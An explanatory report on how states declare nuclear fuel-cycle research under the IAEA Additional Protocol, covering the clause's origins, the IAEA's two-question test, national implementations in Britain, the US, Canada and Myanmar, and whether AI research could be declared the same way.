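# Declaring research under the IAEA Additional Protocol, and whether AI research could be declared the same way

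## Why must states declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material?

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material or hide nuclear activities. It adds to the state's safeguards agreement, a more basic treaty with the IAEA, by expanding what the state must declare and where inspectors may go. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997, and most states with a safeguards agreement have since brought a Protocol into force.

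Article 2.a.(i) of the model text concerns research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the industrial steps for turning uranium into reactor fuel, using it in a reactor and dealing with what remains. A state must give the IAEA a general description and the location of such research if the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls it, or if someone carries it out on the state's behalf. The clause applies to research in which nobody handles any uranium or plutonium. Safeguards originally focused on the material itself, and the research clause exists because of what that narrower system missed.

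### What a safeguards agreement checks

In practice, a nuclear explosive needs a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium with a raised share of the isotope uranium-235). Both materials are difficult to make, and instruments can identify and measure them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) therefore requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude a "comprehensive" safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

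Such an agreement works much like a financial audit. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports its stocks and movements to the IAEA. Inspectors visit the plants, count and measure the material, and compare the results with the state's accounts. If material is missing and the operator cannot explain why, someone may have diverted it.

The legal categories also depend on nuclear material, which means uranium, plutonium and thorium in the forms that the IAEA's Statute defines, but not ore. A "facility" is a reactor, one of a short list of other installations such as enrichment or reprocessing plants, or any place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. An effective kilogram is a unit that takes account of the type of material and its enrichment. A workshop that builds enrichment machines and tests them empty has no nuclear material to enter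 in the accounts.

### Iraq and Programme 93+2

After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been secretly developing nuclear weapons while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025), advice from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to nuclear operators on their reports, calls this discovery the most notable of several events that exposed weaknesses in safeguards in the early 1990s.

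Material accounting is a poor defence against this kind of concealment. An audit checks whether a state's records match its stock, so an inspector has a real chance of noticing if the state takes plutonium from a declared store. But a separate programme that uses unreported plants and material does not affect the declared accounts, so the records and stock at the declared sites can still match.

The IAEA responded with a reform effort called Programme 93+2. According to ONR, its main aim was to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in states with comprehensive agreements. The IAEA could introduce some of the measures under its existing legal authority, but the rest needed new authority, so each state would have to consent to a further agreement. In June 1996 the IAEA's staff gave the Board an annotated outline of an expanded declaration, in which "Part 1" covered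 what states owed under existing agreements and "Part 2" what they would owe under the new one. Committee 24, a committee of the Board, negotiated the text of the new agreement, and the Board approved it at a special session on 15 May 1997.

One dispute in those negotiations concerned the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The NPT does not oblige them to accept safeguards, but they have made voluntary offers that let the IAEA select certain plants for inspection. Some states without nuclear weapons complained that their nuclear industries carried a burden that competitors in the five did not, and they pressed for the new measures to apply widely. By ONR's account, agreement on the model text depended largely on the five stating which measures they would accept. Britain accepted those that would help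 the IAEA detect undeclared activities in states without nuclear weapons, or that would make safeguards work better at the British plants open to inspection. The Protocols of the five, and that of India, still differ significantly from the model, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), a reference entry from an American research centre.

The new declarations cover much more than inventories of material. They include research, the manufacture of certain equipment, exports and plans for the next ten years, among other things. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which is non-binding advice to states, explains how the Agency expects to use this information. It checks the declarations for internal consistency and compares them with other evidence, such as reports of a state's purchases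 abroad or environmental samples, which can carry traces of nuclear work. It also uses them to plan inspections. A state can leave a secret activity out of its declaration, but it must then keep a much longer account consistent with evidence it does not control. Most of the wider declaration's value seems to come from this difficulty.

The negotiators limited the burden of declaring. In its guidelines, the IAEA says the required information balances the benefit of knowing more against the burden of supplying and using it regularly. It does not ask for every detail of a state's nuclear activities, and for research it asks for a general description at the project or programme level.

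### Research that comes before the uranium

Before 1997, the IAEA could already see some research that used uranium or plutonium, because the material brought the work under a state's safeguards agreement. Article 2.a.(i) of the Additional Protocol covers state-linked research that involves no such material. Article 2.b.(i) covers research with no link to the state, but only in the most sensitive fields: enrichment, reprocessing, and the processing of certain wastes that contain plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. For this research, the state must only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. The IAEA writes that these sources together should give it as complete a picture as is practical of the research that bears on the future of a state's fuel cycle. Article 18.a limits what must be declared to work "specifically related" to developing a process or system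 in seven listed areas.

The technical reason for the clause is that engineers can develop some of the most sensitive equipment to an advanced stage without using any nuclear material. The IAEA's examples are centrifuges for enriching uranium, and pulsed columns and centrifugal contactors for separating plutonium.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a tall, thin cylinder, called a rotor, inside a vacuum casing. The rotation pushes the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall slightly more strongly than the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, so the gas nearer the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine achieves only a small separation, and a plant links many of them in series and in parallel. Much of the difficulty is mechanical. The rotor must survive enormous stresses and the violent vibration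 that occurs as it passes through certain speeds, and its bearings must run for years. A team can work on all of these problems with an empty rotor, and needs uranium only to measure how well the machine separates isotopes.

Pulsed columns and centrifugal contactors are used in the other route to a weapon, which is to recover plutonium from fuel that has been in a reactor. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and mixes the solution with an organic solvent. The plutonium and uranium pass into the solvent, while most of the other substances stay in the acid. The equipment has to mix the two liquids thoroughly and then separate them. A pulsed column is a tall vessel in which regular pulses break one liquid into droplets inside the other. A centrifugal contactor mixes the liquids and then separates them within seconds with a spinning rotor. Engineers can study flow rates, droplet sizes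 and the quality of the separation with ordinary chemicals in place of dissolved fuel.

In all three cases, nuclear material arrives late in the work. An inspectorate that learned of a centrifuge project only from its first delivery of uranium would learn of it after the team had solved many of the hard engineering problems. This matters for how the IAEA now plans its inspections. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how its staff analyse the paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. A path is near term if a state could complete it in two years or less, medium term if it would take between two and five years, and long term if it would take more than five. Staff check shorter paths more often and more intensively. They also periodically reassess a state's technical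 capabilities in enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. A state with a proven centrifuge design but no enrichment plant is further along such a path than an inspector could tell from its material accounts.

The research clause can contribute to that assessment only if states declare their research honestly. It gives the IAEA a standing record of what each state has declared. If the IAEA later finds a state buying centrifuge parts, or learns of a centrifuge laboratory from another source, it can ask why the state's declarations do not mention the work.

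### How many states have accepted the Protocol

A state is not bound by the model text until it brings its own Protocol into force. Australia was the first to do so, on 12 December 1997. The United States followed only in January 2009, and Iraq, whose secret programme had prompted the reform, in October 2012. The IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), gives these dates and lists 143 states with a Protocol in force on 31 December 2024. Another twelve had signed one but not brought it into force.

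The IAEA reported that 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, after Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought one into force earlier that year. Of these, 138 have comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol in force. In June 2026 the EU told the IAEA's Board that Guinea and Somalia had brought Protocols into force that year, which would bring the total to 146 if nothing else has changed.

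Some countries with substantial nuclear programmes do not apply an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil, which both enrich uranium, are not on the list for the end of 2024 because neither had brought a draft to the Board for approval. Iran signed its Protocol in 2003 and began to apply it provisionally in January 2016, but has not applied it since 23 February 2021. In such countries the IAEA still has its rights under the safeguards agreement, but it cannot use Article 2.a.(i) to require information about research that uses no nuclear material.

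### The comparison with AI research

Work on artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem of timing. Developers create an AI model through a training run, in which computers process a very large amount of data and gradually adjust the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers usually measure a run's size by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable existing models, and training one from scratch takes large numbers of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Those chips are expensive and the buildings that house them use a lot of electricity, so a large training run is the most conspicuous part of AI development. Training runs are therefore the natural thing for an inspectorate to count,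 much as safeguards inspectors count uranium and plutonium.

Much of the progress, however, comes from research that precedes the large run. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, so the same result takes fewer FLOP. Researchers can often test these methods on small models first. A successful method may make the next large run far more productive, or it may let a developer reach a worrying capability with a run too small to attract notice. In both fields, then, people can make decisive progress before they use large amounts of the input that outsiders can most easily monitor.

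The similarity to AI research weakens once a nuclear project needs nuclear material. A centrifuge team must eventually introduce uranium, which gives inspectors a distinctive substance to look for. AI research never reaches such a point, because small experiments and frontier training runs use the same chips as a great deal of ordinary commercial computing, and finding those chips in a building reveals little about what its occupants are working on. Better methods also reduce the computation a developer needs, so a FLOP threshold that covers every dangerous training run today may miss some later. Nuclear research declarations also supplemented material accounts that the IAEA was already checking. No international body keeps comparable accounts of AI chips or training runs, and a duty to declare AI research to such a body has so far only been proposed.

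## What makes research "specifically related" to the fuel cycle?

Much ordinary science could help someone build a nuclear plant. Centrifuge designers need strong, light materials and good bearings, reprocessing engineers need solvent chemistry, and reactor designers need fast computers. If states had to declare all of this research, neither they nor the IAEA could cope with the volume. Article 18.a of the Additional Protocol therefore defines fuel-cycle research as activities "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of seven areas, and exempts several kinds of work, including basic science.

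### The seven areas

The areas follow nuclear material through most of the fuel cycle:

- conversion of nuclear material, which means changing its chemical form, for example to make uranium hexafluoride for enrichment
- enrichment of nuclear material
- nuclear fuel fabrication, which produces the pellets, rods and assemblies that go into a reactor
- reactors
- critical facilities, which are low-power installations where physicists study how a chain reaction behaves in a particular arrangement of fuel
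- reprocessing of nuclear fuel
- processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235)

The waste entry excludes repackaging waste or conditioning it for storage or disposal, unless the work separates the elements in the waste. Separation is the step that could recover material for a weapon.

Several of these entries name a process applied to the material without specifying the method. Research on enrichment counts whether it uses centrifuges, lasers or a method not yet invented. The list omits uranium mining and the design of nuclear weapons. States report their mines under another clause, but not their research on mining.

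The IAEA reads some of the wording broadly. It takes "reactors" to include the management of spent fuel, and even research on its disposal, which Article 18.a does not mention. It takes "any process or system development aspect" to cover research to improve an existing process as well as research to create a new one. It also counts the parts of a larger project that use no nuclear material, even if other parts do. If one team tests centrifuges with uranium gas while another designs their bearings, the state should declare the work on bearings under Article 2.a.(i).

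### Why the IAEA rewrote its guidelines

States asked for guidelines while they were negotiating the Protocol, and the IAEA published the first version in August 1997. That version did little more than repeat the Protocol's wording on research. Both states and the IAEA found from experience that officials needed more help applying that wording to real laboratories.

The IAEA identifies two difficulties. It can be hard to decide when research is "theoretical or basic", and Article 18.a exempts research on health, the environment and maintenance but not safety research, which overlaps considerably with all three. IAEA staff began revising the guidelines in mid-2002, collected comments from states article by article, and finished the text after a meeting with national authorities in London in October 2003. The new guidelines appeared in May 2004.

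Like the first version, the revised guidelines do not bind states, so a government may read Article 18.a differently, and the IAEA concedes that no guidance could cover every case. It encourages states to ask when they are unsure. Almost every state that submitted declarations before 2004 followed the earlier guidelines, but those barely explained the research clause, so this is weak evidence that states understood it in the same way.

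The 2004 text seems to be the latest edition, since the IAEA's catalogue still listed it under that date in August 2025. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) is a separate, more general publication.

### The two-question test

The 2004 guidelines begin with a description of basic research. Its results may one day find a use, but that use is neither the researcher's motive nor the subject of the work as it stands. The aim might simply be to add to scientific knowledge. To turn this description into a decision, the IAEA poses two questions:

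1. Would the research, if it succeeded, have a direct application?
2. Would that application relate directly, "wholly or in part", to developing a process or system listed in Article 18.a?

If both answers are yes, the state should declare the research.

The questions apply as if the project will succeed, so a state cannot omit it on the ground that it will probably fail. The words "wholly or in part" cover research with more than one use. Under the IAEA's test, a partial connection is enough as long as it is direct, so a government could not argue that a laser project is not "specifically" related to uranium enrichment just because it is also useful to ordinary industry. The treaty's own word is "specifically", however, and a state could insist on a narrower meaning without contradicting any binding text.

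The IAEA's first example is a project to measure the rates of chemical reactions. Engineers will use the results to develop a process for reprocessing spent fuel. The project has a direct application that is on the list, so the state should declare it. The second example involves similar chemistry and might use much the same techniques, but its purpose is to recover a radioisotope for medical use from a target that has been irradiated in a reactor. This work also has a direct application, but the application is medical and so not on the list. The state need not declare it.

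Feasibility studies and simulations are also declarable if they address the development of anything on the list, even if nobody builds or tests equipment. The exemption for "theoretical" research therefore does not cover all work done on paper or on a computer.

The IAEA illustrates this with specimen declarations for an imaginary country, Ruritania. In one, a university is writing software to calculate how fuel changes as it burns in several types of reactor, with the aim of getting more energy from the fuel without reducing safety margins. The entry appears under "reactors". By the next annual update, the team has discovered that it lacks good enough data on how certain isotopes react with neutrons. Its sponsors have approved a side study to find out whether better data exist and, if not, whether the team could obtain the materials to measure them. Such measurements are common in basic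 nuclear physics, but this side study belongs in the declaration because a reactor project needs the answer.

Another Ruritanian entry concerns a method a university developed for separating stable isotopes with lasers. A government laboratory is now studying whether two commercially available laser systems could adapt the method to enrich uranium. That study is declarable, but the university's original work presumably was not, because stable isotopes are not nuclear material. Although the physics is largely the same in both projects, the duty to declare arises when someone applies the method to uranium.

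The test is less clear when a researcher's motive does not match the likely use of the results. Suppose a chemist studies a solvent used in reprocessing out of curiosity, and publishes reaction rates that a plant designer could use immediately. The work fits the IAEA's description of basic research because no application motivated it, but the results arguably have a direct application. In the IAEA's own example, the reaction rates are "to be used" in developing a process, which suggests that the test is whether a use is planned. The guidelines do not address the chemist's case.

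### Safety research and maintenance research

States should generally declare research on the safe operation of the listed processes. The IAEA considers safety part of developing them, because nobody can design a working reactor without figuring out how to control and cool it. Its examples include equipment and procedures that prevent an accidental chain reaction, systems that remove heat after a loss of coolant, and instruments for controlling reactors.

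Research that directly addresses health effects, environmental effects or improved maintenance is exempt. A state does not have to declare a study of long-term exposure to low levels of radiation, or of how radioactive substances move through the environment. The IAEA treats developing a device that checks whether the pipes in a power reactor's main cooling circuit are still sound as maintenance, so a state does not have to declare that either.

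The distinction can be narrow. A device that finds a weakening pipe is exempt, but a system that cools the reactor after the pipe breaks is declarable. Both guard against the same accident, and one laboratory could easily work on both. The IAEA says that any safety failure can affect health, the environment or maintenance, and that these effects are "incidental" to the duty to report. Whether research must be declared depends on the problem it addresses directly.

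This works well enough for a study of radiation and cancer, but less well for maintenance, because the IAEA also wants states to declare research that improves the performance of an existing process. A coating that makes a centrifuge part last twice as long would both reduce maintenance and improve the machine's performance. The guidelines contain no rule for such a case, but they leave some of these decisions to the state's judgement and recommend that it consult the IAEA.

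### Why basic science was left out

The exemption for basic science predates the negotiations in Committee 24. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a history prepared at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, reproduces the staff's 1996 outline of the expanded declaration, part of document GOV/2863. The outline already exempted theoretical and basic research, as well as research on medicine, agriculture, health and environmental effects, and improved maintenance. The final text added only industrial radioisotopes and hydrology.

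The staff did not explain in the outline why they had left out basic science. The closest they came was to state a general wish to spare states "excessive or irrelevant requests". The guidelines later repeated this wish.

When Committee 24 discussed Article 2.a.(i), its members argued mainly about research outside government control. Germany had already told the Board in December 1995 that "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science" carried out nuclear activities, and that most of these activities needed no registration or licence. Egypt and Slovakia proposed dropping the duty to report research without nuclear material altogether. In Rosenthal and colleagues' account of this debate, nobody asks for basic science to be included again. The Committee also worked quickly because IAEA staff had given it a relatively complete draft, according to *Creation of the Model Additional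 Protocol*, a paper on the negotiations. If no state opposed the exemption for basic science, it could have entered the final text with little discussion.

The exemption therefore most likely exists to limit the burden of reporting. A great many university departments do basic research, and the IAEA would learn little from a list of it about where a state's fuel cycle was heading. This is an inference from the general aims of the declaration.

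### A definition that depends on purpose

The 1996 outline also contained an early version of the purpose test. A state would report applied research on enrichment or reprocessing if it was clear that "the intended end-use is a nuclear application". The staff gave examples of what would make this clear, including design features for radiation protection or for preventing a chain reaction, and components made from materials that resist uranium hexafluoride. Uranium hexafluoride gas is highly corrosive and has few uses outside the nuclear industry, so a pump built to withstand it is strong evidence that the intended use is nuclear.

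The two questions of 2004 are about the purpose of the research rather than such physical signs, and the state itself is the first to answer them. The same experiment can therefore be declarable in one laboratory and exempt in another. An inspector cannot tell from a fast-spinning rotor alone whether it belongs in a declaration, because engineers also develop fast rotors for flywheels that store energy. A government that wanted to hide a centrifuge project could describe it as flywheel research. The project would eventually need parts that make sense only for uranium, but there may be no such parts to find in its early stages, especially while it consists of calculations.

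A definition based on purpose could also expand without limit, because most applied research has some direct application and much of it could help a nuclear programme indirectly. The list of seven areas prevents this. A company that develops stronger carbon fibre for aircraft has nothing to declare, even though the fibre might make a good centrifuge rotor. If a team with a link to the state starts testing that fibre for use in a centrifuge, its work relates directly to enrichment and the state must declare it. Officials still have to establish what the team intends, but they can compare its intention with a short list of known processes. Such a list is possible because there are only a few practical ways to produce weapons material, and scientists have known the main ones since the 1940s. A similar clause for AI research would need processes that are about as distinct and stable.

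A closed list can also omit relevant research. The 1996 outline included research on accelerators, machines that drive particles to high speeds and can generate neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. The staff wanted to know about accelerators powerful enough to make gram quantities of fissile isotopes in a year. The final list does not name accelerators, so a state that studied one for this purpose could argue that it had nothing to declare, unless the work also related to a reactor or another listed area.

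Adding accelerators now would be difficult. The Board can amend the Protocol's two annexes, which list manufacturing activities and equipment, and Rosenthal and colleagues note that each state must put such a change into effect within four months. But the Board cannot use this procedure to add an eighth research area, because the seven areas are in Article 18. The IAEA would have to agree an amendment with each state that has a Protocol in force.

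## How have states read the definition?

The IAEA's guidelines are not binding, so each government has to turn Article 18.a into instructions for its own laboratories. Britain, the United States, Canada and Myanmar have published enough of their instructions to compare. These instructions stay close to the treaty's wording. They differ less over the words "specifically related" than over which research the state has promised to declare and how its officials find out about it.

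Published instructions show what officials ask for, which may differ from what the IAEA receives. The declarations are confidential. The Protocol requires the IAEA to protect them, and ONR would commit an offence if it disclosed what British operators had told it, except in circumstances listed in the law. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how two countries treated the same project. They can learn how states declare research in practice only when a government or the IAEA publishes an account.

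### What Britain and the United States agreed to declare

The British version of Article 2.a.(i) differs from the model in two ways. It covers research only if the work is "for or in co-operation with or otherwise relevant to" a state without nuclear weapons. Unlike the model, it also includes research that uses nuclear material, such as uranium or plutonium.

The link to another state is there because Britain accepted the Protocol largely to help the IAEA find undeclared activities elsewhere. ONR tells operators that the IAEA will evaluate British entries alongside the other country's own declarations, to get the earliest possible warning of hidden work there. If a British laboratory reports a joint enrichment project that the foreign institute's government has not declared, inspectors have reason to ask about it. Nuclear material is probably included for a similar reason, since the IAEA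 inspects only selected British plants and could otherwise miss such work.

ONR treats every state as a non-nuclear-weapon state except the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. A project with an Indian laboratory would therefore qualify, although India has nuclear weapons. The words "otherwise relevant to" are harder to apply. A signed collaboration is easy to recognise, but it is unclear whether the words cover a British team working alone on a reactor design that a foreign utility hopes to buy. ONR's flowchart for operators uses the phrase "otherwise related to" such a state, which doesn't settle the question, so the team would do best to ask ONR.

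The American Protocol keeps the Model Protocol's wording on research and requires no foreign connection. Its limits come from a different provision, under which the United States may withhold anything that would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance". The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), which explains the treaty to the Senate, calls this provision the National Security Exclusion. The United States alone decides what the exclusion covers, and in practice the affected federal department makes the decision.

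The State Department adds that the government will declare only unclassified activities, and only those to which it can give inspectors enough access to verify the information. This reverses the order in the model text, under which a state declares research because of its subject and then works out how to protect any secrets during a visit. An American official considers the visit first and may leave the research out if no acceptable visit is possible.

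These differences can matter more than any disagreement about what counts as fuel-cycle research. Suppose a government pays a university group to test a new reprocessing solvent without nuclear material, and the group has no foreign partner. A Canadian group would have to declare the work, and so would an American one if the work was unclassified and open to inspectors. A British group would not, unless the results were relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. If the group instead used uranium and worked with a German laboratory, a British group would have to declare the work under the research clause. American and Canadian groups would fall outside that clause because they used nuclear material.

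Britain and the United States are therefore poor guides to what a state with the full obligations would declare. British guidance still helps show which kinds of work count as fuel-cycle research, because ONR has explained this in some detail.

### Simulants, computer models and waste

ONR repeats Article 18.a and the IAEA's two-question test, but words the second question in two ways. Its instructions for the research clause say the application must be "directly related" to developing a listed process or system, while its table of definitions omits "directly". A project to develop a better steel, which a reactor builder might one day use, could pass the looser version but fail the stricter one. Nothing suggests that ONR meant to widen the test, but an operator who read only the table might report more than the IAEA wants.

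ONR then gives examples of research that operators must report where it relates to a state without nuclear weapons:

- work with nuclear material, or with materials that simulate it
- work with complete items of equipment listed in Annex II of the Protocol, such as reactor pressure vessels, control rods and the vessels that dissolve spent fuel
- computer modelling relevant to the processes and systems in Article 18.a
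- applied research on developing a process, where the intended end use is nuclear

To show what makes an end use nuclear, ONR keeps the two questions from 2004 alongside physical signs from the IAEA staff's 1996 outline, such as components that resist uranium hexafluoride. An engineer can check for these signs even if she doesn't know what a sponsor ultimately wants from a valve, because she will know whether the specification requires it to resist uranium hexafluoride.

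A team's choice of a simulant also reveals something about the purpose of its research. Chemists often use cerium in place of plutonium, for example, because it behaves like plutonium in some reactions and is much safer to handle. The example of computer modelling is less precise, since ONR asks only that a model be "relevant to" a listed process, and a general program for simulating the flow of liquids is relevant to many of them. But ONR introduces the whole list as examples of work "specifically related" to the seven areas, so the narrower treaty wording presumably still applies.

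Some of ONR's examples show that research on the same technique can be declarable for one use and exempt for another. In active neutron measurement, an operator exposes an object to neutrons and infers its contents from the radiation that comes back. ONR's example of how to describe a declared project is the development of such a technique to measure plutonium in canisters of high-level waste. Research on active neutron measurements of non-nuclear material is exempt. ONR also exempts the development of procedures to protect reactor staff from radiation, which it treats as a matter of health, although operators must report "relevant safety-related work".

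ONR follows the treaty's exception for waste repackaging and conditioning that does not separate elements, but the exception can be narrow. In one of ONR's specimen entries, an imaginary university is designing a smelter that turns high-level waste into glass, a standard way of conditioning waste for storage. The project is declarable, apparently because it examines the effect of first removing the uranium, plutonium and related elements. A study of the smelter alone would probably be exempt.

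It is less clear whether research on the final disposal of waste must be declared. In explaining the research clause, ONR does not repeat the IAEA's view that "reactors" include the disposal of spent fuel. It mentions disposal under Article 2.a.(ix), which covers plans for the next ten years, where it uses a wider definition of the fuel cycle that also includes mining. The UK could therefore declare a plan for a disposal site without declaring the research behind it.

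Canada has made the clearest addition to Article 18.a. In 2018, the country's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), published its requirements for licence holders in *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy*. An appendix reproduces the seven areas but extends "reprocessing" to include the "selective separation of elements from nuclear fuel, or from irradiated targets". Targets are pieces of material that operators place in a reactor so that neutrons change some of their atoms. Many medical isotopes come from them.

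The IAEA gives recovering a medical isotope from a target as an example of exempt work. A Canadian chemist developing such a process would find it both on the CNSC's list and among the exemptions, because the same appendix keeps the exemption for medical applications. The chemistry matters because irradiating a target that contains uranium produces a little plutonium in it, and methods for extracting the isotope can resemble reprocessing. The exemptions in Article 18.a apply to the whole list, so the medical exemption most likely prevails, though a cautious chemist would still want to ask.

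New kinds of reactor raise fewer doubts, and neither British nor Canadian officials exempt advanced designs. Fusion is harder to classify. A fusion machine releases energy by joining light atoms, and normally contains no uranium or plutonium. Article 18.a lists "reactors" without specifying a kind, and the treaty's wording supports either including or excluding fusion. ONR does not mention fusion when it explains the research clause. Fusion researchers could argue that a machine without nuclear material is not part of the nuclear fuel cycle. An IAEA official could reply that fusion produces neutrons, which a state could use to make plutonium.

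### Who decides, and whom officials ask

The person who knows most about a project is usually the first to classify it. In Britain, an operator works through ONR's flowchart and contacts ONR if in doubt. ONR checks the declarations for consistency and may ask for clarification before combining them into a national declaration. It revised its guidance after comments from operators and from inspectors who had used an earlier version since 2022, so the guidance reflects some experience with real cases. But ONR reviews only the declarations it receives, so it may miss a project if the researcher wrongly decides it is exempt or has never heard of the duty to declare.

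Canadian officials have tried to reach people who might not know about the duty to declare research. In January 2016, Dalhousie University's *Radiation Safety Declaration Request from CNSC* (2016) told staff and students that the regulator, the CNSC, wanted the university to declare all fuel-cycle research that used no nuclear material. Anyone doing such work had a little over two weeks to tell the university's radiation safety officer. The notice included the relevant parts of Articles 2 and 18, with the exemptions, and the CNSC had supplied examples. Each researcher or student therefore had to interpret the treaty before anyone else saw the project.

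A radiation safety officer is an awkward choice for this clause, though it is understandable given that the officer already deals with the regulator. Someone who designs centrifuge bearings or writes reactor software may never handle anything radioactive, and so may have no reason to read messages from that office.

A later handout from the CNSC (2020) tells research institutions to report their fuel-cycle research by 1 March each year and lists the seven areas. It keeps the words "specifically related" but leaves out the exemptions for basic science, medicine and maintenance, and the exception for repackaging waste. A physicist who relied on the handout might therefore report work that Canada does not have to declare to the IAEA. Officials can remove an unnecessary entry, so this mistake is easier to correct than the omission of a project they have never heard of.

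Canada's legal position was also weaker than the handout implied. Canada's Additional Protocol came into force on 8 September 2000. The CNSC regulates mainly through licences, and some of the research that Canada had promised to report needed no licence. Licence holders had a general duty to help Canada comply with its safeguards agreements. Those without a licence could report voluntarily, and some did, according to the official explanation published with *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (Canada Gazette, 2025).

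The CNSC consulted for years before it closed this gap. In 2016 it contacted about 200 licence holders that it thought might do relevant research or manufacturing, or hold small amounts of nuclear material, and it separately consulted organisations without licences. More than 200 people and organisations, including universities and hospitals, took part in two workshops in November 2021. Canada registered the resulting regulations on 26 September 2025, about 25 years after its Protocol came into force. They require anyone who does fuel-cycle research, licensed or not, to report its location and a description by 15 March each year. Researchers must also keep supporting records and accept verification by the CNSC and the IAEA, and they can face a financial penalty if they do not comply.

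This is the best published evidence of how a state with the full obligations has carried them out. It shows that a state can have a Protocol in force for decades without placing a specific legal duty on everyone whose research it must report. Canada's earlier declarations were not necessarily incomplete, since it may have learned of nearly all the research through requests and voluntary reports.

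Article 2 of the Protocol treats state-linked research differently from private research, but the new Canadian regulations make no distinction based on who paid for the work. They do limit the duty to activities "in accordance with the safeguards agreement", and a company might argue that this phrase restores the distinction. In the Canada Gazette, the CNSC describes the duty more simply, as applying to "any person in Canada" who does such research. In practice, researchers probably report and the CNSC decides which clause applies.

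Myanmar uses a checklist. The person completing it ticks yes or no for government research in each of the seven areas, and a separate line covers private research. The checklist doesn't include the words "specifically related" or any exemptions. Anyone who ticks yes must then describe the project on a second form, including its objectives and the intended application of the results. Officials could use those answers to leave basic science out of the declaration, even if the person completing the checklist ticked yes.

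The table compares the four countries. A dash means that the published text adds nothing to the treaty on that point.

| | Britain | United States | Canada | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on what to declare | A link to a state without nuclear weapons | Unclassified work that inspectors can visit | What the safeguards agreement covers | None on the checklist |
| Research using nuclear material | Included | Outside the clause | Outside the clause; holders report the material separately | No distinction on the checklist |
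| Who decides first | The operator, with ONR's flowchart | Federal departments decide what to withhold | The researcher or institution | Whoever completes the form |
| Universities | Appear in ONR's specimen entries | — | The CNSC sends requests and held workshops | — |
| Waste | Exempt if only repackaged or conditioned without separation | — | Same rule in 2018, but missing from the 2020 handout | Listed without the exception |
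| Computer modelling | Counts if relevant to a listed process | — | — | — |
| Reactors | No exemption for new designs; fusion not mentioned | — | No exemption for new designs; fusion not mentioned | Listed without detail |

### Disagreements over scope

Governments have published general positions, but outsiders are unlikely to hear of a dispute about a particular project, because declarations are confidential and the state and the IAEA can settle it in private. The United States told the IAEA in advance how it expected the Agency to judge whether an American declaration was complete. According to the State Department, the Agency should consider only whether the information on civil nuclear activities is complete, correct and internally consistent. On that view, leaving out weapons research cannot make a declaration incomplete.

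The department also writes that the United States will have undeclared material and activities, some of them at civil sites, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this. This understanding, as the United States describes it, fits the position of a nuclear-weapon state, which accepts safeguards voluntarily. A state without nuclear weapons could not rely on it, because the model text contains no similar exclusion.

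In Canada, the disagreements have been between the regulator and the people it regulates. At the workshops in 2021, most questions were about whether the new requirements or exemptions applied to particular organisations. When the government published draft regulations in 2024, it received 44 submissions from 12 commenters, some of whom wanted the definitions and the scope of each provision to be clearer. The regulations also covered nuclear material, imports and exports, so not all of these questions were about research.

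The CNSC explained the intended scope at a public session in November 2024 and left most of the requested definitions for later guidance. It has since drafted a second version of its 2018 document. The first version was for licence holders, but the CNSC says the new one is for "anyone" who carries out the relevant kinds of research. Public consultation on the draft closed on 19 April 2026.

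## What does a research declaration say, and what does it leave out?

Once officials decide that a project falls under Article 2.a.(i), the state reports it to the IAEA as a short entry in a table. In the sample declarations for Ruritania, the IAEA's imaginary state, each project gets one paragraph, and the country's first research declaration has only five entries.

### What goes into an entry

For each project, the IAEA asks for the stage of the fuel cycle, the location and a general description. The stage is one of the seven areas in Article 18.a. If a project is relevant to more than one stage, the state names the others in the comments column.

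The location must be precise enough for the IAEA to tell where it is relative to others the state has declared, and to identify it unambiguously when giving notice of a visit. The state gives the name and address of the organisation doing the work, even if it also names a parent body, and adds geographic coordinates if the address leaves any doubt. A project with several locations needs a separate entry for each, including those in other countries. If the work takes place on a nuclear site, the state also gives a reference to the building, which it must describe in another declaration that includes a site map.

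The general description should contain:

- the title of the project
- a project number or other unique label
- the state's connection to the project
- a brief account of the work, including who does what if several organisations share it
- the objectives, and how far the team has met them
- the intended application of the results, if the objectives do not make it obvious
- the name and location of any collaborating organisation in another state

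The description must also make the project's time frame clear. ONR asks British operators for a scheduled completion date. Because British declarations can include research with nuclear material, ONR also asks whether a project uses any and, if so, roughly how much. Neither the IAEA nor ONR lists staff numbers, budgets or technical results as things to report.

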